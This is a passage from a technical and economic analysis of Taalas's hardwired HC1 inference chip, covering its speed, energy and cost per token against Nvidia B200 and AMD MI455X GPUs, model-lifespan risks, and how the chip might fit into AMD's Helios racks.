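Taalas's chart compares how fast each machine generates an answer for one user, but data centres buy GPUs to serve many users at once. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, plots a curve of each system's speed per user against its total output. Taalas's chart covers only the end of that curve where GPUs do worst.

In April 2026 Lambda, a cloud company, reported results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs running Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights. The server produced 160,403 tokens per second in the test with no limit on response time, and 128,750 in the interactive version. According to Nvidia, the interactive version requires the first token to arrive within half a second and 99 percent of tokens after that to come at a rate of at least 33 per second for each user.

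The totals are about 20,000 and 16,100 tokens per second for each GPU. A single B200 with a large batch produces about as much text as an HC1 serving one person, so the chart's 48-fold lead does not hold for total output. The HC1 uses much less hardware, however. It has one die made in an older process, while a B200 has two dies, each about as large as the HC1's, and also needs HBM.

The main difference between the HC1 and a B200 is how long users wait. At 33 tokens per second for each user, a B200 takes 30 seconds to generate a 1,000-token answer, but it can generate up to about 490 answers at once. The HC1 generates one answer in 0.06 seconds and then starts the next. Both chips therefore finish 16 or 17 answers per second. If 490 requests arrived together, the B200 would finish all of them after about 30 seconds. The HC1 would finish the last at about the same time, but the average user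 would wait half as long and the first would hardly wait. The HC1 can thus serve many users one at a time, and The Next Platform makes the related point that it doesn't need batches to respond quickly.

The HC1 might also be able to work on several conversations at once. The space for one 6,144-token conversation could hold three of 2,000 tokens, and different layers might process them at the same time. If the conversations did not slow each other down, total output would rise to about 51,000 tokens per second. No published measurement shows this, so 17,000 tokens per second is the safer figure.

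The two tests also differ in ways that probably favour HC1. In MLPerf, the model summarizes news articles, so the prompts are much longer than the answers. Lambda's totals include the time spent reading them, whereas HC1's figure covers only writing speed. Taalas has not published a prompt-reading speed. If HC1 reads no faster than it writes, a 1,000-token prompt takes as long as a 1,000-token answer, which would halve the chip's output. If each layer can start on the next prompt token while later layers process the previous one, the same prompt would take only about 2 milliseconds. MLPerf also requires accuracy close to that of the original model, and HC1 might not meet that requirement.

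### Energy and cost per token

Energy per token is power divided by speed. One HC1 card at 200 watts and 17,000 tokens per second uses about 12 millijoules per token. The ten-card server at 2,500 watts, including its ordinary processors, uses about 15 millijoules per token. Both figures assume that the cards draw their stated power while each serves one user at full speed.

Lambda did not report power for its MLPerf runs, so the GPU figures below use maximum ratings of 1 kilowatt for each B200 and about 14.3 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server. The actual draw was probably somewhat lower. The HC1 total assumes that every card generates text continuously.

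| | Ten HC1 cards | Eight B200s, no time limit | Eight B200s, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens per second | 170,000 | 160,403 | 128,750 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 17,000 | no minimum | at least 33 |
| Server power | 2.5 kW | 14.3 kW | 14.3 kW |
| Energy per token, accelerators only | 12 mJ | 50 mJ | 62 mJ |
| Energy per token, whole server | 15 mJ | 89 mJ | 111 mJ |

The HC1 uses roughly a quarter to an eighth as much energy per token as a GPU server handling many users at once. A B200 serving one user at 353 tokens per second would need 2.8 joules per token at its rated power, about 240 times as much as an HC1 card. That calculation overstates the GPU's energy use, because a GPU draws less power when lightly loaded. The B300 that Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested drew 461 watts with one user and 869 watts with sixteen. Bajic claims "10X less power" but does not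 specify the machine or batch size he is comparing it with.

The length of the conversations also affects the GPU figure. In *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) measured three models of 7 to 14 billion weights on Nvidia GPUs. The bytes read per token differed by less than 0.2 percent, on average, from the size of the weights divided by the number of users, plus the size of one user's KV cache. They predicted energy per token from these two quantities and the time taken, with errors of at most 3.73 percent. Batching therefore saves less energy when conversations are long. On the B300, with 16,000-token conversations, going from one user to sixteen cut energy per token only from 994 to 347 millijoules, and each user waited three times as long for a token.

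The HC1's short context limits it to short conversations, which are the ones GPUs handle most efficiently in large batches. Its energy advantage might be greater with long documents, but they don't fit on the chip.

The evidence on cost is weaker. Bajic says the system costs 20 times less to build than the state of the art. The Kaitchup gives $0.0075 per million tokens for HC1 and compares it with the $0.10 that Cerebras charged for the same model in February. The first figure appears to be an estimate of production cost, while the second is a selling price, which also has to cover idle time and profit. Heise online noted at the time that Taalas had not announced a price for the chip.

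An HC1 card generating 17,000 tokens per second all year would produce about 536 billion tokens. At $0.0075 per million, they would cost roughly $4,000. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would account for only about 5 percent of this, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the cost of the hardware and how busy it is. A B200 rented for an assumed $4 an hour and running at Lambda's interactive rate would produce a million tokens for about 7 cents. The HC1 would be about nine times cheaper, but only if operators kept both machines fully occupied.

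### The DeepSeek R1 figures

Taalas also published figures of 12,000 tokens per second per user and 7.6 cents per million tokens for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Wccftech wrote that the company had already achieved this speed with 30 chips, but The Kaitchup, whose author worked with Taalas, labels the result a simulation.

The published chip capacities show that the Kaitchup is right. Each of the thirty chips would have to hold 22.4 billion weights, nearly three times what fits on HC1 and slightly more than the 20 billion planned for HC2. HC2 did not yet exist in February, so the figures are a projection and not a second benchmark alongside the Llama result.

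The projected speed would also require faster chips. At 12,000 tokens per second, each token has 83 microseconds to pass through R1's 61 layers, or 1.4 microseconds per layer if moving data between chips takes no time. HC1 takes about 1.8 microseconds for each layer of the much smaller Llama model. If each of the 29 transfers between chips took 2 microseconds, only 25 microseconds would remain for R1's layers, and each would have to run more than four times as fast as a Llama layer does on HC1. Taalas says that HC2 will be faster, but not by how much.

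The projected cost seems to assume that several users share the chips. For a single user, 30 chips running R1 at 12,000 tokens per second would use about 42 times as much chip time per token as one HC1 running Llama. If the chips cost the same, R1 would cost about 32 cents per million tokens. To reach 7.6 cents, Taalas would need either chips that cost a quarter as much or about four users' tokens being processed at once on different chips. The second is more plausible, since one user's token would occupy only one of the 30 chips at a time.

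## Turning a model into a chip, and when that pays

A chip for one model is affordable only if it reuses almost everything from the chip before it. Taalas reduces a model's trained weights to the few bits that its ROM cells can hold. Automated design software then works out where each metal connection has to go. Futurum describes a flow that turns weights into a chip design. Because the arithmetic is digital, Taalas should be able to test how well the reduced model answers on ordinary computers before paying for any silicon.

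The finished design goes to TSMC, a step engineers call tape-out. TSMC builds chips in layers on a silicon wafer, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above. Cherney, who interviewed Bajic for Reuters in February 2026, reported that a Taalas chip has roughly 100 layers and that only two of the metal layers change between models. Those two layers can change the dimensions of the model's matrices as well as the weights, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips*, so the next model doesn't need to have the same shape as Llama 3.1 8B. After TSMC finishes the wafers, the chips must be cut, tested and packaged before they go onto cards.

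Taalas says turning a model into a chip takes about two months, but accounts differ on what that includes. Bajic counts from receiving an unfamiliar model to having working hardware, and The Next Platform counts from weights to cards that can run inference. Cherney says TSMC's fabrication alone takes two months, while SiliconANGLE calls it the tape-out time. If Cherney is right, design and packaging take additional time, and the total is probably closer to three months. Futurum cautions that the figure comes from Taalas and needs validation in production.

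### Part-finished wafers

Taalas's two-month schedule is too short to make a 100-layer chip from a blank wafer. If a factory needs a day to a day and a half per layer, a common planning figure, 100 layers take 100 to 150 days. That fits the six months Cherney gives for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The schedule therefore suggests that TSMC builds wafers up to the first customized layer in advance and stores them until a model is ready. Cherney's description of a "nearly complete chip" that Taalas then customizes supports this, but the description does not mention a stock of wafers, and Taalas has not confirmed one.

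The practice would not be new. A reader with chip-design experience commented on a SemiAnalysis article that design changes confined to the metal layers are cheaper and quicker, usually because the factory is holding many wafers that are ready for the metal. In the early 2000s, several companies sold "structured ASICs", chips with a standard base that customers finished with their own wiring. *Assessing the structured-ASIC alternative* (Wilson, 2004) attributed most of the cost difference between structured ASICs and fully custom chips to the base wafer. EE Times' *Taalas Specializes to Extremes for Extraordinary Token Speed* reports that Taalas borrowed ideas from structured ASICs.

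Those older chips also make the two-month claim more believable. Fujitsu's AccelArray took four to eight weeks to go from physical design to prototype, compared with 28 weeks for a full custom chip, according to Bursky's *Fast-Turn ASIC Platform Delivers ASIC Performance With FPGA Flexibility*. Since those times cover only a prototype, Taalas may likewise be able to show a first working card in two months but need longer to deliver thousands.

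"Nearly complete" may also be an overstatement. The weights are connections to individual transistors, so the customized layers are probably near the bottom of the wiring, and TSMC would have to add every layer above them afterwards. If 30 layers remained, adding them would take 30 to 45 days and leave a few weeks for packaging and tests.

### Why two layers cost less than a new chip

Each layer of a chip needs at least one photomask, and masks for advanced processes are very expensive. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* estimates that the masks for a straightforward hardwired version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, would cost $6 billion. That design needs more than 200 different chips, each with its own full set of masks costing just under $30 million. The paper calls this economically prohibitive. Its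 proposed remedy, like Taalas's, is to cut the number of masks.

Taalas needs new masks for two layers and can reuse the rest. This saves somewhat less than 98 percent of the mask cost, because masks don't all cost the same. The SemiAnalysis commenter notes that the lower metal layers need very fine detail, while the upper ones are coarser. If the two customized layers cost $1 million per chip design, the masks for a model the size of DeepSeek R1, which needs at least 34 different HC2 chips, would cost $34 million. Full mask sets at $30 million each would cost about $1 billion.

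Reuse also saves engineering work. The SRAM, adders, power supply and external connections stay the same, so Taalas has to check only what the new wiring changes. It spent a total of about $30 million, with a team of 24, to launch the first HC1. It does not have to pay for the base design again for later models that use it.

### What a token costs

The cost of a token from a hardwired chip depends on how widely the operator can spread two fixed costs, the work of preparing the model and the price of the hardware:

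cost per token = (F/N + C + energy cost over the service life) ÷ tokens served in that life

Here F is the one-off cost per model, N is the number of chips made and C is the cost of each chip. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for cheap hardwired chips in an older 28-nanometre process, shows how much N matters. Its version of Llama-2-7B costs $165 per unit to make, and the masks cost $2 million to $3 million. At the midpoint of that range, the masks add $250 to the cost of each unit if 10,000 are made, but only $2.50 if a million are made.

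Neither AMD nor Taalas has published F or C for HC1, so the example below uses assumptions:

- F is $5 million: $1 million for masks and $4 million for engineering, checking and test chips.
- C is $3,000. A Hacker News commenter, dust42, estimated 6-nanometre silicon at about $0.20 per square millimetre, or $163 for HC1's area. Waste at the wafer's edge and defective chips might raise that to $500. The other $2,500 covers packaging, testing, the card and a tenth of a server.
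- Each card produces 17,000 tokens per second, is busy half the time and, with its share of the server, draws 250 watts around the clock. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

With 10,000 cards and a service life of three years, F/N is $500, electricity costs $657 per card and each card produces 804 billion tokens. The total cost per card is $4,157, or about half a cent per million tokens. If the operator retires the cards after one year, each card uses only $219 of electricity but produces only 268 billion tokens, so the cost per million tokens rises to 1.4 cents, 2.7 times as much.

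| Cards made | Three-year life | One-year life | Three-month life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 cents | 20 cents | 79 cents |
| 1,000 | 1.1 cents | 3.1 cents | 12 cents |
| 10,000 | 0.5 cents | 1.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 100,000 | 0.5 cents | 1.2 cents | 4.6 cents |

Beyond about 10,000 cards, a larger order hardly lowers the cost, because F is already a small part of it. The one-year column is slightly too pessimistic, since the operator can put new cards in the old servers.

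Whether these costs are low enough depends on the cost of using GPUs instead, and estimates of that vary widely. AI Central's *Hardwired* gave about 2 cents per million tokens for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on comparable open models in early 2026. Rental prices have risen a lot since then, and Tunguz's *The GPU Revenue Ladder* shows an index of B200 rents going from $4.40 to $8.08 per hour in six months. At the higher rent, a B200 running Llama 3.1 8B at Lambda's interactive rate costs 14 cents per million tokens if it runs constantly, or 28 cents if it is busy half the time.

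In the 10,000-card example, the operator recovers its costs in under three weeks when compared against 28 cents, but in about eight months against 2 cents. The rent also covers the owner's building, staff and profit, which are not included in the HC1 figure. If AMD sold each card for $7,000, twice the production cost assumed in this example, the operator would need about 16 months instead of eight.

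Bajic has said that the economics work if a customer keeps a model for roughly three months or longer, according to TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026). On these assumptions, his claim holds against GPUs rented at late-2026 prices but not against the cheapest GPU estimate. The comparison also assumes that HC1's answers are as good as those of the Llama model running on the GPU. If they are closer in quality to those of a model with 1.7 billion weights, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimated, a GPU could run that smaller model for much less.

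### Enough traffic to keep the chips busy

HC1 is so fast that it takes enormous traffic to keep it in use. At half load, 1,000 cards would generate 268 trillion tokens per year. By comparison, *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, covers 100 trillion tokens across all models. The Next Platform suggests that customers might order a few hundred thousand to a few million Taalas chips. A small model is unlikely to need that many, but 300,000 HC2 chips would make only about 8,800 copies of a model that takes 34 chips.

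When demand for a model drops, at night for instance, a GPU operator can load another one, but a hardwired card sits idle. At 5 percent load instead of 50, the three-year cost with 10,000 cards rises from half a cent to 5 cents per million tokens.

For a large model, service life may decide whether hardwiring pays. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model run on 34 HC2 chips each, with F at $40 million and each chip still costing $3,000 and drawing 250 watts. Each copy serves four users at once, each at the 12,000 tokens per second that Taalas projected for DeepSeek R1, and is again busy half the time. A million tokens then cost about 7 cents if the chips are used for three years, or 20 cents if they are used for one. NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* says the cloud company DeepInfra cut its cost per million tokens for a large mixture-of-experts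 model from 20 cents on older GPUs to 10 cents on Blackwell. It also claims a fourfold total gain with 4-bit weights, which implies 5 cents.

On those figures, the hardwired version would answer much faster, but it would be far too expensive over one year and slightly more expensive than the best GPU result over three. Serving 16 users per copy instead of four would cut the costs to about 5 cents over one year and 2 cents over three. The number of users per copy depends on how many KV caches fit in the chips' SRAM, which Taalas has not published. For large models, that capacity matters as much to the economics as the price of masks.

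### Are models replaced too quickly?

Release dates are a poor guide to how long a model stays in use. This weakens the usual objection to hardwired chips, which is that a model will be out of date before its chip has paid for itself. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* says new models now arrive almost monthly, but many customers skip most releases. AI Central argues that companies settle on one version for months or years once they have built software around it and checked its answers.

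Retirement dates are better evidence. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put a model's life at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. It also describes OpenAI's plan to shut down six models on 23 October 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both available to developers since March 2023, would by then have lasted about three years and seven months. The youngest, o4-mini, came out in April 2025 and would have lasted 18 months. All six would have lasted longer than the trackers' current estimate, but the newer ones for much less time than the older ones. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice.

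These dates show how long a provider kept a model available, but use can drop much sooner. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak, and finds that lifespans in research are getting shorter. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) also finds that the dominant models changed over a year of traffic.

Another difficulty for HC1 is that typical prompts in the same traffic data stayed in the thousands of tokens, while the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than a hundred. The cost example counts only output tokens, so a customer with long prompts and short answers would get much less out of each card than the table indicates.

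*State of AI* found that some groups of early adopters stayed with a model after newer ones appeared, apparently because it was the first to do their particular job well. Other models lost every group of users at a similar rate, and some groups of DeepSeek users left and came back. An operator would find it hard to tell, before putting a model into silicon, whether its users would stay.

Open models have no owner who can switch them off, and their use is even more uneven. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) surveyed servers left open to the internet that were running Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own machine. Among 26,087 model names, the median appeared on only 18 days. Llama 3, the 2024 predecessor of HC1's model, appeared on 360 of 362 days, as did a model from the French company Mistral. This is only weak evidence for a small group of durable models, because the survey counted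 installed models rather than the work they did, and the paper suggests that some owners may have set up a server and then rarely changed it.

ServeTheHome gives a more useful example in gpt-oss, which many people still use although newer models of its size are better. The site argues that companies build workflows around such a model, so a base load persists for some time. An operator could buy enough hardwired chips to serve that base load and use GPUs for demand above it. If use fell to half its peak after a year, the model's lifespan would be over by the definition used for research models, but chips bought to serve half the peak would still be fully used.

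The time needed to make the chips also adds to their cost per token. If customers drop a model 12 months after its release and the cards take three months to arrive, the cards have nine months to earn back their cost. In the 10,000-card example, that raises the cost from 1.4 to 1.8 cents per million tokens. Anyone choosing a model for a chip has to predict how popular it will be a year or more later, while a GPU operator can wait to see which models become popular.

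### Taalas's replies

Bajic's first reply is that people grow attached to older models. TBPN Digest reports that he cited the continuing commercial use of GPT-3.5 and the complaints when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. OpenAI later put GPT-3.5 Turbo on its October shutdown list, even though businesses were still using it. OpenAI can reuse its hardware for newer models, but a provider that owned thousands of chips hardwired for GPT-3.5 would have had a good reason to keep the model running.

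LoRA adapters are another reply, but they won't close the gap to a much better successor.

Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as customizing chips for it in reasonable volume. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, that would mean $10 million, which is believable if the model needs only a few different chips. The ratio can't hold for every model. Meta used about 1.46 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, which comes to roughly $3 million at an assumed $2 per hour, and a hundredth of that, $30,000, would not pay for the masks.

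The money spent on training a model is already gone, whichever hardware runs it. Customizing a chip for the model pays if the savings over running it on GPUs exceed the cost of customization. A model that was cheap to train but serves heavy traffic can therefore justify a chip better than an expensive one with few users.

Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* adds an argument from outside Taalas, suggesting that legislation and a growing wish within the industry to slow down could keep each generation of models in service longer. That would help hardwired chips, but a buyer in 2026 could hardly count on it.

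AMD's ownership changes who bears the risk. On its own, Taalas had to pick the right model and find enough customers before interest in that model faded. Harold, in *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference*, expects large cloud companies to be more comfortable with an AMD system that runs most of the work on programmable chips and only a stable part on dedicated silicon. Harold also thinks Taalas's design process may be worth more to AMD than the HC1 chip, and Futurum suggests that AMD could use the process to hardwire parts of a GPU for a particular customer.

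### Handing over the weights

Bajic says Taalas chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because the model was openly available, which kept the logistics simple. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret. To get a hardwired chip from AMD, they would have to entrust those weights, at least in reduced form, to a company that also supplies their competitors. TSMC would receive them too, because the mask patterns contain them.

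Every finished card would then carry a physical copy of the model's weights. A thief could in principle strip a chip layer by layer and photograph the connections under an electron microscope. People have long read small mask ROMs this way, although reading a chip with billions of weights would take far more work. When a contract ends, an operator can erase the weights from a GPU's memory, but would have to destroy a hardwired card to remove them.

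A company that designs its own chips avoids part of this problem. Techzine mentions reports that Google is developing an internal chip called Frozen v2, which hardwires parts of its Gemini models' architecture. Google would not have to show its weights to a competing chip designer, though it would still have to trust the factory with whatever it hardwired. Open models are the easier market for AMD, but customers there can also choose among many companies that serve the same model on GPUs.

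### Faults that appear late

An operator who replaces the chips because of a serious fault in the model pays for them twice. In the 10,000-card example, a second production run would cost $35 million, or somewhat less if the operator keeps the servers. The operator would also need GPUs to run the corrected model for the two or three months until the new cards arrived. Tests on ordinary computers before tape-out should catch much of the damage from quantization, but they cannot catch a weakness that nobody discovers until millions of people have used the model.

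Manufacturing faults are a separate risk, which grows with the number of chips. ServeTheHome describes a hypothetical model spread over ten different chips, where nine come back working but sit idle until the tenth is ready. If each design had a 98 percent chance of working the first time, the chance that all 34 designs for DeepSeek R1 would work would be about 50 percent. The real odds may be better because the designs share nearly all their layers and come from the same software, but an error in that software could spoil all of them at once.

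### The memory shortage

HC1 has no HBM, which matters more in 2026 than it did when Taalas designed the chip. When AMD bought MEXT, which makes memory-optimization technology, in June, it said memory had become "a critical constraint" for cloud and business customers (AMD, 2026). Harold sees a wider move away from HBM while memory is so expensive.

With short conversations, an HC1 card generates about as many tokens per second as a B200 running a large batch. A B200 carries about 180 GB of HBM, so each HC1 card could free up to 180 GB for other work. When a company can't get enough HBM at any price, chips that don't need it let the company build more machines. HC1's 6-nanometre process is also older than the ones used for the newest GPUs, so Taalas should face less competition for factory capacity.

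Cheaper memory would weaken this advantage. An operator who bought hardwired cards in 2026 for three years of use would be betting partly that memory would stay expensive, because if its price fell, GPUs would get cheaper after the operator had already paid for the cards. The saving would also be smaller in the systems AMD has announced, since their Instinct GPUs have their own HBM. The cards would reduce AMD's need for memory only if a customer could buy fewer GPUs for the same work.

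## The Instinct GPUs and Helios racks that Taalas chips would join

AMD's current GPU for large AI systems is the Instinct MI455X, which it launched on 23 July 2026. AMD says the chip has 432 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, with a bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second. That is about three times the capacity of an H200 and nearly five times the bandwidth.

*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), describes the MI455X as a package with eight compute dies stacked on two base dies, which hold cache and memory controllers. Two more dies handle connections to other chips. All twelve dies together contain 3,470 square millimetres of logic silicon, more than four times the area of HC1.

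AMD sells the MI455X GPU inside Helios, its rack-scale system. Each rack holds 72 of these GPUs and 18 "Venice" EPYC processors, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). The rack totals below are the per-GPU figures multiplied by 72, and the link speeds are for one direction.

| | One MI455X | Helios rack |
|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 432 GB | 31 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1,680 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 40.3 quadrillion | 2,900 quadrillion |
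| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 20.1 quadrillion | 1,450 quadrillion |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 5 quadrillion | 360 quadrillion |
| Links to GPUs in the same rack | 1.8 TB/s | 130 TB/s |
| Links to other racks, with two network cards per GPU | 0.2 TB/s | 14 TB/s |

Each compute tray holds four GPUs and one EPYC processor, and 18 of these trays fill most of the rack. Six more trays hold 12 Broadcom network switches, and every GPU connects directly to every switch. The bandwidth out of the rack is about a ninth of the bandwidth inside it.

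AMD specifies direct liquid cooling for the MI455X but gives no wattage. If a rack and its share of the cooling drew 200 kilowatts, a plausible figure for a machine this dense, a gigawatt would run about 5,000 racks, or 360,000 GPUs. A server of ten HC1 cards draws 2.5 kilowatts, so power would hardly limit how many cards AMD could add. Space is a tighter constraint because, according to Shan and colleagues, up to 12 thick data cables already share each thin compute tray with cooling tubes and power lines.

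Each switch has 512 lanes, of which the GPUs use 432, so the rack has enough spare lanes for about 13 more GPUs. AMD could in principle attach Taalas chips to those lanes, but the cabling that Shan and colleagues describe covers only the lanes in use. Taalas also planned to connect its cards through PCI Express, which these switches don't support. The MI455X's connection dies do support it, so a redesigned tray could link the GPU and the Taalas chip directly.

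### What each part does with a request

An EPYC processor receives the request, converts the text to tokens and adds it to a batch. If the model is working as an agent, an EPYC processor may also run the tools it calls. The GPUs then carry out prefill, where their arithmetic speed matters most. An MI455X needs at least 3.2 milliseconds to process a 1,000-token prompt for Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit numbers, or 0.8 milliseconds with 8-bit numbers. An H200 needs 16 milliseconds with 16-bit numbers. During decode, HBM bandwidth again limits the speed.

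The links inside the rack matter in both stages if a model is spread over several GPUs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each GPU can hold a few experts, and the switches carry each token's activations to the GPUs that hold the experts it uses.

The network between racks can carry KV caches. Many operators run prefill on one group of GPUs and decode on another, so that long prompts don't delay answers already in progress. Shan and colleagues estimate that an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek R1 produces about 290 MB of KV cache at 8 bits. One GPU's two network cards could send that cache to another rack in 1.5 milliseconds at full speed.

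AMD once planned to give each GPU up to a terabyte of slower, cheaper memory as well, but dropped it from the final design. Shan and colleagues attribute the change to the shortage. Operators can keep the caches of paused conversations in the EPYC processors' memory or on solid-state drives, or have the GPUs recompute them.

### Llama 3.1 8B on one MI455X

Dividing 23.3 terabytes per second by 16 GB gives a ceiling of about 1,450 tokens per second for one user with 16-bit weights. The ceiling is 2,900 with 8-bit weights and 5,800 with 4-bit weights. HC1's 17,000 tokens per second is about 12 times the 16-bit ceiling and three times the 4-bit ceiling.

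The actual gap would be wider. If the MI455X lost about 0.8 milliseconds per token between operations, as the B200 seems to have in Taalas's test, it would generate about 1,000 tokens per second with 4-bit weights, and HC1 would be about 16 times as fast.

Using more of the rack wouldn't help much. Its combined memory bandwidth would in theory allow over 100,000 tokens per second, but each token requires 64 exchanges between GPUs. At 10 microseconds each, the same as for the H200s, these exchanges limit the speed to about 1,560 tokens per second. Matching HC1 would require each exchange to finish in less than a microsecond.

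The MI455X generates far more tokens in total when it serves many users. After loading the model at 16 bits, it has room for the KV caches of 396 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. Each pass then reads all 432 GB of memory, which takes 18.5 milliseconds. Each user gets at most 54 tokens per second, but the total can reach about 21,000. That is more than one HC1 generates, and each conversation is longer than the 6,144 tokens that Taalas's service accepts.

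### What a GPU can do that a hardwired chip can't

An MI455X can run any model that fits in its memory. DeepSeek R1 needs about 340 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on one GPU but would require at least 34 HC2 chips. Even a model with 2.8 trillion weights would fit on the four GPUs of a single tray. For a single user, though, one MI455X can generate at most about 1,260 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, roughly a tenth of what Taalas projected for its 30 chips.

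The GPUs' bigger advantage may be in handling long conversations. Shan and colleagues describe a new benchmark built from about three months of SemiAnalysis's work with coding agents. The median request had 140,000 tokens of input and only 396 of output. One firm's coding sessions are a narrow sample, but fast generation should be most valuable for this kind of work. Even for DeepSeek R1, which has a compact cache, 140,000 tokens would take about 5 GB, while HC1 has less than 1 GB of SRAM.

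In that data, 99.2 percent of the median request's input repeated text the system had already processed. With unlimited memory for KV caches, a system could therefore skip nearly all the prefill. HC1's small SRAM has hardly any room for these caches.

GPUs can also train models, which a chip with fixed weights can't do. Meta uses Instinct GPUs in production for training, ranking and recommendations, according to *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026).

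A GPU can run a new model on the day of its release, though usually not yet at its best speed. AMD says its GPUs did this for Meta's Muse Spark Open, and 杨 reports the same. Shan and colleagues tracked AMD's improvements to DeepSeek V4's speed on the older MI355X over the model's first 47 days. Taalas needs about two months to make its first cards for a model, so they would arrive after much of this early tuning.

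### What ROCm would need

ROCm is AMD's software for running programs on its GPUs. Most operators use it through a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, which handles incoming requests. For each step of the model, ROCm supplies a compiled routine, called a kernel, and starts it on data in the GPU's memory. The same GPU can multiply one pair of matrices and then a different pair.

A hardwired chip does not need most of these kernels, because its matrices are part of the circuit. ROCm would have to treat the card as a device with essentially one operation, continuing a given text. A driver would need to report which model and version the card contains, which LoRA adapters are loaded and how much SRAM is free. The serving program would use this information to send suitable requests to the card and the rest to the GPUs.

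Moving a conversation between the two chips is harder. The GPU would have to produce a KV cache in the card's layout and precision. Its copy of the model would also have to match the card's quantized weights closely, or the quality of the answer might change partway through. AMD would need to test for such errors, which are easy to miss. Shan and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's score on a mathematics test fell from about 94 to 80 percent on AMD GPUs, but only when the system handled 64 requests at once.

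AMD hasn't published a driver, programming interface or software plan for Taalas chips, and its August announcement mentions ROCm only in passing. The nearest existing software is ATOMesh, an AMD program that directs requests to separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode and moves KV caches between them. Its routing logic is separate from the code that runs the model, so AMD could plausibly add a card that runs models very differently.

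The engineers who would combine Taalas chips with Instinct GPUs already have a lot to finish. The MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to rewrite and retest many kernels. In July, PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, had only basic support for the new chip and no automated tests on it. Shan and colleagues found that SGLang could not yet spread a model's experts across many Helios GPUs. Five or six engineers were responsible for AMD's whole plan for MoRI, the library that moves data between GPUs.

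AMD and Anthropic agreed in July to use Claude to speed up ROCm development and the tuning of programs for Instinct, according to AMD (2026). Shan and colleagues think coding agents weaken Nvidia's advantage in software staff, but they report that AMD's engineers don't have enough stable GPU clusters to test what the agents write.

### Customers and first deliveries

AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Su told analysts that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online by early November, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). AMD's data-centre revenue for the quarter reached $8.5 billion, up 97 percent from a year earlier. That figure includes EPYC processors, for which demand is also rising quickly, so it is a poor measure of Helios sales alone.

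When AMD reported its results for the third quarter of 2025, it had an agreement with OpenAI for 6 gigawatts of GPUs, with the first gigawatt starting in the second half of 2026. Oracle planned to install 50,000 GPUs, starting in the third quarter of 2026. AMD (2026) announced that Meta agreed in February to deploy up to 6 gigawatts. Anthropic agreed in July to deploy up to 2 gigawatts, with the first starting in the first half of 2027. Microsoft, which had skipped two generations of Instinct after trouble with the MI300X's memory and software, has also chosen Helios. Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of Microsoft's racks.

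These orders are weaker evidence of customers' preferences than their size suggests, because AMD is helping to pay for some of them. OpenAI and Meta receive AMD shares as they buy more GPUs and AMD's share price rises. Shan and colleagues calculate that at a share price of $600, the shares could be worth about 105 percent of what the customer paid. AMD has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and $1 billion in Meta.

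AMD claims that Helios produces up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's competing rack. That comparison uses AMD's own estimates of both output and rental prices.

In July, before the first deployments, Shan and colleagues warned that AMD was having trouble producing the racks. Signals weaken on the copper cables between the GPUs and the switches, so up to 85 percent of the links need retimers, chips that restore the signal partway along. Each rack needs more than 550 retimers, which add cost and power use, and technicians have to tune them when they start up the rack. The loose cables AMD used inside the trays are slow to install and can fail, and the cable connections at the back of the rack were proving unreliable.

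AMD's Helios racks reached customers roughly when the company had promised. Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, reported that Su described Helios in late October as "now running at Meta". Other accounts from the same weeks were more cautious. 杨 wrote that Meta had installed Helios and begun testing it, and 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*, citing Reuters, described Meta as testing early systems.

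"First racks" could mean a handful or several hundred, and a rack that works in October may still prove unreliable after months of heavy use. The next few quarters will be a harder test because AMD is increasing Helios production. It forecasts revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion, and plans about 3 gigawatts of deployments in 2027, or around 15,000 racks at 200 kilowatts each. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that Su told analysts AMD had secured the parts, including memory.

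### The GPU made for Meta

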